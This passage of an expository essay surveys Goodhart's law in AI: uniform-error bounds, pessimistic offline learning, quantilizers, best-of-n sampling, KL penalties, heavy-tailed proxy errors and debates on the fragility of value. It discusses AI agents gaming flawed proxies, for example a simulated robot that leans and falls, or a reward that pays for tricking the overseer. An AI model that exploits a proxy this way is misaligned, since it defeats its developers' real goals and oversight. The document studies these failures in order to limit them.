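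Finally, the designer has to supply all the information in advance. In the toy example, a designer who could wait to see which colour came up would need only about 9 bits instead of 9 billion. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on agents that keep learning people's preferences as they act. The theorem shows how much information is needed to prepare for every contingency with little or no ability to generalise. This matters to anyone who plans to set a powerful agent's goal once and then let it act, but it doesn't establish how well real learners generalise.

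### Errors that never disappear

Maier, Maier and David (2025) observe in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some error always remains. A finite network can't represent every function, a finite sample never matches the world exactly, and training stops before it finds the best fit. Even with perfect training, the objective would differ from what the developers want.

All of this is true, but a proxy that is wrong by 0.001 at every state also has an error that never disappears, and maximising it loses at most 0.002. The argument works only if the errors are large at states an optimiser will choose. The three training errors add up to a shortfall in average performance, which doesn't show that the errors at those states are large.

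Maier and colleagues fill this gap with results about extreme errors. If extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme values of the goal, optimising harder keeps helping. If they are more common, optimisation eventually becomes useless or harmful, and in some cases the expected value of the goal falls without limit. These results cover only particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, since the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. They add that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will stop helping, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal.

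Value can't fall without limit if utility lies between 0 and 1. The results also concern the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest-scoring options, which can be a poor guide to harm. Suppose the three top options have true utilities of 1, 0.99 and 0.98, and the proxy scores them 0.98, 0.99 and 1. The correlation is −1, the worst possible, but the optimiser loses only 0.02. The argument is still right that developers can learn very little about extreme errors from ordinary data, so they can't rule them out unless they know something else about the proxy.

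### When structure helps

Suppose, for example, that utility is known to be a weighted sum of features such as health, friendship and beauty, each measured from 0 to 1. If the proxy uses the same features with slightly wrong weights, its error at any state is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. With ten features and an error of at most 0.005 in each weight, the uniform error is at most 0.05, and the two-epsilon bound limits the loss to 0.1.

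The loss is actually at most 0.05. The same mistaken weights apply to the best state and the chosen one, so an error in a weight matters only to the extent that the two states differ in the corresponding feature, and they differ by at most 1. This bound holds even for states unlike any in the data, as long as the features still measure what they should. Errors in the weights also can't produce the isolated spikes Cross worries about, because changing a weight changes the scores of many states at once.

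Researchers often assume this form. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) notes that work on imitating experts commonly treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. According to *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), developers commonly build reward models by freezing a trained network and fitting only a small final layer. If that layer is linear, its output is a weighted sum of features the network has learned.

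Learning the weights requires data in which the features vary separately. Suppose health and friendship each have a true weight of 0.5, but every person in the data has equal amounts of both. A proxy that gives health a weight of 1 and friendship a weight of 0 would fit any amount of such data perfectly. But it would give a score of 1 to a world of healthy people without friends, when the true score is 0.5.

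Knowing all the features isn't enough if the weights are badly wrong. Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every feature people care about but may trade the features off differently than people do. If no feature can grow without limit in the feasible states, maximising such a proxy leads to a state where no feature can increase without another decreasing. They prove that this can be the worst such state, or arbitrarily close to it. In their example, a restaurant manager that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. The theorem puts no limit on how wrong the trade-offs are, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for small errors in the weights.

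Structure can also help when utility isn't a weighted sum. Suppose it is a sum of 100 unknown functions, each of which depends on only one of the 100 numbers that describe a state. We can sample the state at the centre of the cube, then change one number at a time to each of its four other grid values while keeping the rest at the centre, which takes 401 samples in total. Because the contributions add up, we can calculate the utility of all 5^100 grid points exactly, and every other state is within 0.1 of a grid point in each dimension. This gives the same guarantee that previously took 8 × 10^69 samples.

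The method needs more samples when the numbers interact. If utility is a sum of functions that each depend on two of the numbers, the method takes 79,601 samples, and with three it takes about 10.4 million. These sample counts are still manageable, but they assume perfect answers. Without interactions, the method computes the utility of a grid point by adding 100 sampled values and subtracting the central value 99 times. If each answer could be wrong by 0.01, the computed utility could be wrong by 1.99, so noisy human judgments would require many more samples.

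Human value probably also has more interactions than that. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that the thrill of discovery is worth much less without a real discovery, and perhaps worth nothing if no one is conscious to feel it. If the value of each good thing depends on many others being present, a utility function that sums small separate parts has the wrong form.

The features may be wrong as well. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that guarantees for known features can produce misleading confidence when applied to the features a deep network has learned. A network might have a feature that tracks friendship in ordinary life but also responds to a convincing simulation of it. Accurate weights on that feature would not help once an optimiser could build the simulation.

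*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network that has to discover the relevant feature. A state is a list of d random numbers, and the true reward depends on a single weighted combination of them. The number of training steps needed to find that combination grows roughly as a fixed power of d, and in the easiest cases in proportion to d. This is far slower than exponential growth, though one hidden combination is a very simple structure.

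The guarantee still depends on how strongly the policy optimises. In Higuchi and colleagues' model, the policy works like the Boltzmann optimiser at the railway junction, with a power of 1/β. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by 0.1. With β at 1, the error makes that answer about 1.1 times as likely relative to the others, but with β at 0.01 the factor is about 22,000. Lowering β makes the policy better at finding high rewards but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so their results favour an intermediate range of β.

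### Can machines learn what people value?

Katja Grace's argument against fragility relies on how well machines learn complicated concepts from examples. Someone describing a human face in words might forget the nostrils, but a modern system trained on pictures produces faces that look right in almost every respect. Leaving consciousness or boredom out of a list of human values seems to Grace like a similar mistake, and a system that learned what flourishing looks like in many situations should make much smaller ones. Grace adds that even a written description might come quite close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

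This is a good objection to treating Yudkowsky's omissions as typical of learned values. But a system that generates faces is meant to produce typical ones, so it mainly needs to be accurate about ordinary faces. A system that searched for the image with the highest possible "face" score would need to be accurate about every image it could construct. One commenter made this point in reply to Grace, and expected any maximiser to find and exploit the bugs in its model of human morality. The worry has a precedent in a 2015 paper, cited by Marklund and colleagues, on neural networks that confidently classify images no human can recognise.

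In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett offered a different argument, based on how well language models judge ordinary moral questions. A reader summarized it as follows, and Barnett accepted the summary with one caveat. If someone in 2000 had produced a 100-line program that specified human values perfectly, everyone should have concluded that human values were fairly simple. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was a much longer and imperfect program, but its understanding of human values was about as good as that of a person at the 85th percentile. The part of GPT-4 that represents values must also be simpler than the whole, because the model contains a great deal of other knowledge.

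Barnett claims that a usable description of human values exists before any superintelligence does, so developers could in principle direct a later system to use it. This goes beyond predicting that a superintelligence will understand human values, which hardly anyone disputes. The later system might still ignore it or look for inputs for which the description gives absurd answers.

The argument does count against the independence assumption in Marklund and colleagues' first theorem. If the utilities of different outcomes were independent, no model of limited size could do better than chance on an endless supply of new cases. Language models do much better than chance on new cases of familiar kinds, so human values must have considerable structure that machines can learn.

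It provides much less support for uniform accuracy. The summary says that GPT-4's judgments withstand almost all the disturbances that arise in practice when nobody is trying to mislead it. A powerful optimiser might search for exactly the cases that this leaves out. Barnett's caveat was that the argument concerns the complexity of value, not its fragility. A simple utility function is easier to learn, but a small error in learning it can still lead to an outcome with no value. Suppose utility is happiness multiplied by consciousness, each measured from 0 to 1. This formula is simple, but a proxy that leaves out consciousness may choose a state with perfect happiness scores and no consciousness, which has zero utility.

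### Accuracy where the optimiser can go

A proxy needs to be accurate only at states an agent can reach, and these may vary in far fewer ways than the world does, because one action may affect many features together. Suppose 100 numbers describe the world, but the agent controls it through only three dials, each running from 0 to 1. If no number changes faster than the dials do, 125 samples are enough for a uniform error of 0.1 over all the states the agent can reach. A more capable agent may find more ways to control the world, and more samples would then be needed.

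Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, based an account of Goodhart's law on this idea. Marks was responding to a theorem about a robot that maximises a proxy omitting some of the things a person values. If the robot can vary everything freely within a limited budget, it reduces the omitted things to their minimum. Marks objected that good things tend to go together among easily reachable states, so increasing some without the rest takes considerable skill. At any given level of capability, a proxy should therefore still lead to good results if its error is small enough. The tolerable error shrinks as agents get better at separating the things people value.

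The two-epsilon bound is consistent with this, even though it holds for an optimiser of any power, as Neth's example shows. The true utility is happiness plus beauty, and the planner considers only happiness. Let the proxy be twice the happiness, which puts it on the same scale as the true utility without changing the planner's choice. The proxy's error at any state is then the difference between happiness and beauty. Suppose planners differ only in how far apart they can push happiness and beauty.

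| Largest difference the planner can create | Uniform error over reachable states | Two-epsilon bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.34 |
| No limit except resources | 4.25 | 8.5 | 2.40 |

The proxy is the same in every row, but its uniform error grows because a more capable planner can reach states where happiness and beauty diverge. Marks uses "error" informally to mean how poorly a proxy resembles the true utility, and by that standard a proxy good enough for a weak planner may not be good enough for a strong one. But if the proxy were within 0.2 of the true utility at every possible state, no planner could lose more than 0.4, however capable.

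Limited capability can also make a poor proxy useful, as Marklund and colleagues show in a result they call Goldilocks' law. They begin with an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true utility. The agent can shift the mixture towards policies with higher proxy scores, but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a better expected result than not optimising, provided the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true value. A slight push towards the proxy helps whenever proxy scores and true values correlate positively across those policies, and even a tiny amount of information can create such a correlation. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is or how a designer would know when to stop.

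Marks argues that AI systems will get better at separating the things people value but may also get better at learning values, and that the outcome depends on which happens faster. Grace describes a similar race between the influence of AI systems and people's ability to correct them. Grace argues that mistaken values need not be permanent if AI gains power gradually, and that the world already contains many powerful agents, such as corporations, whose goals differ from everyone else's. One reader replied to Marks that the race can go badly in many more ways than it can go well, so the optimists should bear the burden of proof. But the number of ways something can happen doesn't determine its probability, and Marks proposed looking for evidence instead. A market is a moderately powerful optimiser that maximises a proxy made up of profits, customer ratings and professional reviews. If it already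 sells people air conditioners that are very different from the ones that would serve them best, the safe margin of error is probably narrow.

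## What can be guaranteed without accuracy everywhere?

A proxy can be badly wrong about almost every state and still lead to a good choice. Suppose an optimiser can reach a million states, and the proxy scores one of them at 0.85 and all the others at 0. That state is actually worth 0.9, and some of the others are worth 1. The uniform error is 1, but the optimiser picks the state worth 0.9 and loses only 0.1. So for one fixed set of options, uniform accuracy is sufficient but not necessary for a good outcome. A weaker condition is useful if developers can establish it more easily.

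### Proxies that never overrate

As Buckman and colleagues' bound implies, overestimates need a limit at every reachable state, but underestimates need one at only a single good state. Suppose the proxy overrates no reachable state by more than ε and underrates some good state g by at most ε. If the optimiser chooses c, then

u(c) ≥ û(c) − ε ≥ û(g) − ε ≥ u(g) − 2ε.

If the proxy never overrates anything, one ε drops out, and the optimiser loses at most the underestimate of g.

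Agents that learn from fixed records can get such a proxy by scoring options pessimistically. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates the method with a choice among options that give random rewards. The agent averages the recorded rewards for each option and subtracts a margin for chance error, which gives a lower confidence bound. It then chooses the option with the highest bound.

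Suppose there are a million options and every reward lies between 0 and 1. One option has an average reward of 0.8, and people have tried it 10,000 times. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 with 10% probability and 0 otherwise, and people have tried each once. About 100,000 of these poor options then have an observed average of 1, so an agent that chooses the option with the highest observed average picks one of them and has an expected reward of 0.1.

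To be 95% sure that none of the million averages is off by more than its margin, the agent can use a margin of √(17.5/(2n)) for an option with n trials. That is 0.03 for the option with 10,000 trials and almost 3 for an option with one trial. The agent then no longer favors the options with perfect records, and it picks the good option. With a billion options instead of a million, the margin for the good option would rise only to 0.035.

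The agent therefore needs plenty of data about one good option, but not about all of them. This greatly reduces the data needed when an agent makes many choices in a row. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences, and if each leads somewhere different, no dataset can cover them all.

With many steps, though, the lower bound is harder to calculate, because how well the records cover a policy depends on how the world responds to it. Jiang and Xie describe a method that keeps every candidate value function that fits the records well enough, and scores each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it. The guarantee requires the true value function to be among the candidates, so the designer still has to know something about its form. Pessimism also protects only against having too little data. If the recorded rewards measure happiness and ignore beauty, the lower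 bound covers only happiness.

The drawback of pessimism is missed opportunities. If an untried option in the example is worth 1, the agent passes it over and loses 0.2. If the best well-tried option were worth only 0.3, the guarantee would be for about 0.3, however good the alternatives. An agent that learns by trial and error usually favours options it is unsure about, because trying them brings new information. A pessimistic agent keeps to well-tried options, so it may never discover better ones.

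### Limiting the optimiser

Another approach leaves the proxy's errors uncorrected and limits how strongly the optimiser can exploit them. Let D be a reference distribution, such as the distribution of a chatbot's answers before further training. A policy P obeys a density cap of 1/q if it makes no state more than 1/q times as likely as D does. If q is 0.05, for example, P can make no state more than 20 times as likely as it is under D.

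Now let ε be the proxy's average error under D instead of its uniform error. For any policy under the cap,

Σ P(x)|û(x) − u(x)| ≤ (1/q) Σ D(x)|û(x) − u(x)| = ε/q.

The policy's expected proxy score is therefore within ε/q of its expected true utility. This holds for every policy under the cap, so ε/q bounds the uniform error over policies rather than states. The usual proof then shows that maximising the proxy under the cap gives an expected true utility at most 2ε/q below that of the best policy under the cap.

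If ε is 0.001 and q is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.04. If q is instead 0.0001, the bound is 20, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bound can be halved. No state is both overrated and underrated, so the overestimates and underestimates together make up the average error, and the total loss they cause is at most ε/q. That gives 0.02 and 10 in the two cases. The bound cannot be improved further without more information, because the proxy might overrate 5% of the states by 0.02 each and match the true utility on the rest, and the optimiser might choose only from that 5%.

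To get a useful guarantee, developers must therefore keep q well above the average error. With a million equally likely options, a q of one in a million lets the optimiser pick any option with certainty. The loss is then at most a million times the average error, the same limit as for unrestricted maximisation.

A density cap can make even a catastrophic proxy nearly harmless. In the spiked proxy example, suppose states run from 0 to 1, each state's true utility equals its number, and the spike is at state 0, the worst state. A policy that chooses at random from the 5% of states with the highest proxy scores will land on the spike about 3 times in 10,000. Its expected true utility is 0.9747, compared with 0.975 for the best policy under the same cap. If q were one in a million instead of 5%, the policy would land on the spike every time.

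This guarantee needs only an average error, which developers can measure, but it holds only relative to other policies under the cap. If one answer in a million is excellent, a policy under a cap of 20 has at most a 0.002% chance of giving it. Marklund and colleagues' result on limited capability also favours moderate optimisation, and the density cap adds a rule for how much optimisation is safe.

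### Quantilizers

Among policies that satisfy the cap, the one with the highest expected proxy score gives the highest-scoring state as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. These states make up the top q of the reference distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed this policy in 2015 and named it a quantilizer. A 0.05-quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top 5%, measured by probability under the reference distribution.

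Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *New paper* (2015) summarises the main guarantee. If actions have costs that the proxy ignores, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

This helps with an old objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result, which is that building a maximiser may be an excellent way to get that result. If an action drawn from the reference distribution has a one in a million chance of building a maximiser, an action chosen by a 0.05-quantilizer has at most a 20 in a million chance.

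*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when quantilization offers the best available guarantee. In its model, true utility is the proxy plus a hidden part, and human demonstrations serve as the reference distribution. The agent knows only that the hidden part's average over the demonstrations is not too low. If the hidden part also has an upper limit, so that an action's true utility can't exceed its proxy utility by more than a fixed amount, some quantilizer offers the best guarantee. If it has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either copying the demonstrations or maximising the proxy. If it has neither, only copying offers any guarantee.

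The average hidden value can be misleading when large positive and negative values cancel out. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and half have −1,000. The average is 0, but a quantilizer might choose only from the bad half. MIRI lists ordinary actions with very high or very low utility among the cases where quantilizers do badly. The ε/q bound avoids this problem by using the average absolute error, but knowing that this average is small is a much stronger assumption.

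Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, the goal was for a simulated robot to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned over and fell. Quantilizers, trained to copy only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, beat the maximisers on true reward in all three games. Compared with copying all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, although the paper's abstract says that they outperformed the baselines. One of those two games was pinball, the only game in which the theory gave quantilizers a useful guarantee. The trained agents only approximate true quantilizers, so they can fall short of that guarantee.

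Repeated decisions weaken the cap. If a chatbot may make each word up to twice as likely, given the words before it, a reply of 100 words can become 2^100 times as likely, or about 10^30. Applying the cap to whole replies solves this but allows much less improvement in each word. Long plans have the same problem, and every step of a harmful plan may look ordinary on its own.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an agent that sees falsely high rewards in some states can limit its loss by choosing at random among the states with high observed rewards. If 100 states look equally good and at most 10 have false rewards, a random choice avoids those 10 at least 90% of the time, while a maximiser might settle in one of them permanently. The bound on the loss becomes weak if the agent has to spend most of its time travelling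 between the good states.

Every version of the guarantee depends on the reference distribution. The guarantee is poor if actions drawn from that distribution often lead to disaster. If the distribution puts nearly all its probability on a single action, as an accurate model of a particular person might, there is little to choose from.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling obeys a density cap of n. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n draws, and the chance of this is at most n times the chance of getting it in a single draw.

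The average loss is easy to limit. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score from a batch of n loses at most the sum of the proxy's absolute errors on those answers, compared with choosing the truly best one. If the proxy's average error is ε, the average loss is therefore at most nε. With an average error of 0.001, this limit is 0.02 for a batch of 20. For a batch of 1,000 it is 1, which is uninformative if utilities run from 0 to 1.

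Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well this method competes with a given good policy. Let C be the average, over that policy's answers, of how many times more likely it makes them than the original chatbot does. For a policy that draws from the best 5% of answers in their original proportions, C is 20. If s is the reward model's root-mean-square error and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about

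C/n + s√n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Larger samples are more likely to include a good answer, which reduces the first term, but also more likely to include a badly overrated one, which increases the second.

When C is 20 and s is 0.001, the two terms are equal at about 740 answers, where each is about 0.027. No method can guarantee a loss much below s√C, which is about 0.0045. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't reach this level in general, no matter how n is chosen.

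They propose a method that can. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by (score − λ)/β, or by 0 if that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.01, no answer can become more than about 100 times as likely. This density cap is built into the method, and drawing more samples doesn't loosen it. With the usual KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score, so at the same β a rare answer could become up to e^100 (about 10^43) times as likely.

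In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n became less accurate after a certain number of samples, while the new method's accuracy barely declined. Developers still have to choose β, and the ideal value depends on C and s, which they may not know.

### Why a KL limit is weaker

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so a policy can make a rare answer far more likely while the divergence stays small. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain answer one time in a billion, and training raises this to one time in a hundred without changing the relative frequency of the others. The answer is now 10 million times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.15, less than the 0.19 that results from keeping the better of two samples. Fluri and colleagues' discouraging result for penalised training relies on the same weakness.

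Policies with equal KL divergences can therefore carry very different risks. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 in tasks such as summarisation before the true score began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach that divergence, and its cap would then be 60,000. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to the same divergence may exceed that cap.

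### Errors that are rarely extreme

Some proxies remain useful under unlimited selection even though their errors are unbounded. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) write the proxy as true utility plus an error, and model optimisation as a random choice among states whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. They study how true utility changes as the threshold rises.

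What can be guaranteed depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. Suppose half the states have a true utility of 1 and half have a true utility of 0, and each state's score is its true utility plus an independent error. To score above 10, a good state needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so nearly every state that scores above 10 is good. If instead the chance of an error above x is proportional to 1/x³, an error above 9 is only 1.37 times as likely as one above 10, so a high score is much weaker evidence that a state is good.

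| Selected scores | Good states, normal errors | Good states, errors with 1/x³ tails |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| Above 3 | 94% | 77% |
| Above 10 | 99.99% | 58% |
| Above 100 | Almost 100% | 51% |

Errors are light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least as fast as an exponential, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. With heavy tails, mild selection helps in this example, but hard selection is little better than a random choice. Thomas and Kwa call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove that it happens when the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than true utility. If true utility has no upper limit and the errors are independent with tails lighter than any exponential, expected true utility instead rises without limit as selection gets harder.

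Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so the two-epsilon bound gives no guarantee here. The proxy succeeds because large errors are rare and no more common among bad states than good ones. But ordinary data provide little evidence about whether extreme errors are this rare.

### How much does independence assume?

A reader objected that the model assumes from the start that the proxy is true utility plus some noise. One could call the difference between two unrelated functions an error, but selecting for one function would not increase the other. Kwa replied that the model is natural when a proxy leaves out something people value or rewards something extra, such as a way to trick the overseer. Kwa also expected a trained proxy to match true utility because it had picked up real features of the data, not by coincidence. But Kwa accepted that independence is an extremely strong assumption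 and probably the biggest weakness of the work.

The objection is right about independence but not about the sum. Any proxy equals true utility plus some error, so the sum assumes nothing. Assuming that the error is independent of true utility builds true utility into the proxy, because a state worth one unit more then scores one unit higher on average. A proxy unrelated to true utility doesn't meet this condition, because its error (the proxy minus true utility) falls on average as true utility rises.

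Kwa's two cases also differ in whether the error is independent of true utility. An extra reward for tricks might be independent, but an omitted value usually isn't, because it is part of true utility. For Neth's planner, the error is minus the amount of beauty. If happiness and beauty varied separately, selecting for happiness would still raise true utility and leave beauty at its average. But when resources are limited, selecting for happiness uses up resources that could have gone into beauty.

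Proxy errors that average zero at every level of true utility don't guarantee a good outcome. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true utility is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right except where true utility lies between −1 and 1, and there it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly every state with a very high score then comes from this noisy range, so average true utility approaches 1 as the selection threshold rises. The paper gives this limit as 0, but that is a mistake, because the better states in the range need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold. If the noisy range ran from −2 to −1 instead, hard selection would lead to states worth about −1, which is worse than choosing at random.

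### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues also prove that a KL penalty can't control heavy-tailed errors. Suppose one answer in a billion has a proxy score above 1,000 purely through error. A chatbot that gives such answers 1% of the time adds at least about 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If one answer in 10^18 scores above a million, the chatbot can get the same gain by giving such answers once in every 100,000, with a KL divergence of 0.0003.

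In general, a policy can achieve any average proxy score with a KL divergence from the original chatbot as close to zero as we like. If true utility is light-tailed, the expected true utility of such policies ends up no higher than the original chatbot's. A density cap would prevent this, because it limits how much more likely rare answers can become.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text and text from a chatbot, and most of the evidence suggested light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models scored very highly. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, and the text was so improbable that this would have produced a KL divergence of more than 13. They couldn't search every possible text,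 so some may score higher.

Light tails alone don't explain what Gao and colleagues observed, since independent errors with light tails shouldn't make the true score fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on true utility, perhaps because the features that earned undeserved reward also made the answers worse. They add that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

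## Is fragility a claim about error on unfamiliar states?

Calling a utility function "slightly wrong" could mean that its description is nearly right or that its scores are. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, gives an example where the description is nearly right but the scores are not. Putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes about one bit of its description, but maximising the result leads to the worst state available. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the flipped and rescaled function scores the best state 0 and the worst state 1, so its uniform error is as large as possible. Omitting boredom is also a small change to a list of values, but the resulting function has its largest error at the endless replay, which is the state a maximiser would choose.

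Other small changes are harmless. Suppose the true utility is 1 − (x − 0.5)², where x lies between 0 and 1, and the proxy has 0.51 in place of 0.5. The uniform error is about 0.01. The optimiser picks x = 0.51 and loses only 0.0001 in true utility. According to the proposal, human values probably fall between these extremes. A substantial share of the approximations that might end up in an AI system would lead to catastrophe, and a substantial share would turn out well.

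Wentworth's reading of fragility includes the theorem that great harm requires a large error at some reachable state. It adds the claim that such errors lie among unfamiliar states, which the theorem doesn't show.

### Sensitivity or distance?

In the review of Grace's essay, Turner argued that people debating whether value is fragile were often debating different propositions. Turner treats fragility as a sensitivity, meaning how much worse the outcome becomes for people when the starting point changes a little. The answer depends on what changes and on the rules for how the future develops from there, which Turner calls the dynamics. The change might be a small error in a maximiser's utility function, or a small error in the training of an agent that is still learning. The same flawed function may be ruinous in a maximiser but tolerable in a quantilizer.

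This could explain why the debate keeps repeating itself. Two people may agree completely about how far the AI's values are from human ones, but one will call value fragile because they expect a single maximiser to take over quickly, while the other will deny it because they expect many weaker systems with fairly decent incentives.

Wentworth wanted to keep the dynamics out of the definition of fragility, so that people could study it once, as a fact about values, and apply the answer to many scenarios. Wentworth proposed asking under which measures of distance value is fragile, and letting each scenario determine which distance matters. In a rapid takeover, the relevant distance might depend on which states are similar in the AI's model of the world. In an economy of competing AI-run companies, it might depend on which outcomes are equally profitable.

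They eventually found a formulation that Turner liked. In it, utility depends only on the world state, and the dynamics determine which states are reachable. An error is harmless if the reachable state with the highest proxy utility is also nearly the best by true utility, and this stays true across a fairly general range of limits on which states are reachable. Wentworth hoped for a compact criterion for identifying harmless errors, while Turner hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

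If any set of states might turn out to be the reachable one, then by the converse of the two-epsilon bound, a proxy is harmless exactly when some nondecreasing rescaling brings it close to the true utility everywhere. Uniform error is therefore the right distance for someone who knows nothing about the dynamics. Knowing more about them can only reduce the number of states where the proxy must be accurate.

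Wentworth also offered a toy model of how the reachable states matter. The true utility is 1 − 50a² − 0.005b², where a and b measure how far a state is from the best one in two directions. Moving 0.1 from the best state lowers utility by 0.5 in direction a and by 0.00005 in direction b. If only b can vary, every reachable state near the best one is almost as good, but if a can vary too, maximizing a proxy that misplaces the best state by 0.1 in that direction loses half the utility.

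A different kind of small error reverses this conclusion. Suppose the proxy is the true utility plus 0.01a + 0.01b. Its peak moves by only 0.0001 in direction a, where true utility falls steeply, but by 1 in direction b. The shift in b lowers true utility by 0.005, 10,000 times as much as the shift in a. So which direction is more dangerous depends on whether a "small error" means a small shift in the peak or a small amount wrongly added to the utility.

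Wentworth admitted that the model had a very long list of problems. One is that it covers only states near the best one, and the curvature there gives no information about a state as different as the endless replay.

The strength of the optimiser also affects which distance is useful. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which analyses best-of-n sampling, measures a reward model's error with a "tilted" average of the squared errors. A parameter β controls how much extra weight the largest errors get, and as β grows without limit, the tilted average becomes the square of the uniform error. The usual formula for a tilted average is

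(1/β) log(average of e^(β × squared error)).

Suppose a proxy scores a million equally likely options and makes a single error, of size 1. The tilted average is 0.000001 when β is close to zero, about 0.002 when β is 10, 0.72 when β is 50 and 0.97 when β is 500. The proxy is therefore nearly perfect if distance is measured with β near zero, but nearly useless if it is measured with a large β. The large-β distance matters more as the optimiser gets stronger, so choosing a distance for Wentworth's question means considering Turner's dynamics again.

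Research on reward functions gives another reason not to ignore the dynamics. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and another gives 0.5 either way. They are equivalent if every coin is fair, but not if the agent can choose a loaded one. EPIC, an earlier measure of the distance between reward functions, was designed to be independent of the environment. *STARC* proves that, in any environment, a small EPIC distance does not guarantee that the loss is a small share of the range of possible totals. STARC distances, which take the environment into account, do guarantee this.

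The same paper compared these distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss, and a STARC distance of the same type had 0.856. A version of EPIC based on the largest gap had a correlation of only 0.052, although using the largest gap mattered less for STARC distances. A distance that allows for the worst case can therefore predict the usual case very poorly. A large uniform error makes a disaster possible without making it likely.

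### The angle between two goals

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that prompted Wentworth's slogan, uses an angle to measure the distance between reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of a state and an action. A policy also gives each combination a number, which is how often it takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying the two numbers for each combination and adding up the results gives the policy's expected total reward. A reward function therefore works like a direction in space, and the best policy is the one furthest in that direction.

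Karwowski and colleagues represent the possible policies as a solid with flat faces. To compare two reward functions, they remove from each the part that contributes the same amount under every policy, then measure the angle between what remains. The angle is zero if and only if the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying either function by a positive number doesn't change the angle, so it doesn't depend on the unit of utility.

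A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can rise and then fall. Let x and y describe how a policy differs from the starting policy, which is at ⟨0, 0⟩. Suppose x + y can't exceed 1, y can't go below −1, and the proxy is x. The agent moves straight to ⟨1, 0⟩, where x + y reaches its limit. From there it can increase x only by reducing y, so it moves along that limit to ⟨2, −1⟩.

- If the true reward is x + 2y, its angle to the proxy is 63 degrees. It rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0.
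- If the true reward is 2x + y, the angle is 27 degrees. It rises to 2 and then keeps rising to 3.

In real problems the agent meets many such limits, and each one turns it further from the direction it would take without them. Karwowski and colleagues varied the environment, the reward functions and the strength of optimisation, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The environments were small and artificial, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

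If developers know that the angle is at most θ, they can avoid the fall by stopping the agent when its gain in proxy reward per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the example, that length is 1, and the gain per unit is 1 before the first limit and 0.71 after it. The threshold is 0.89 if θ is 63 degrees, so the agent stops at ⟨1, 0⟩, but it is 0.45 if θ is 27 degrees, so the agent continues.

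The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because the agent has to stop as soon as any reward function within the permitted angle might start to fall. An agent that knew only that the angle was at most 63 degrees would stop at ⟨1, 0⟩ even if the true reward were 2x + y, and would get 2 instead of the possible 3.

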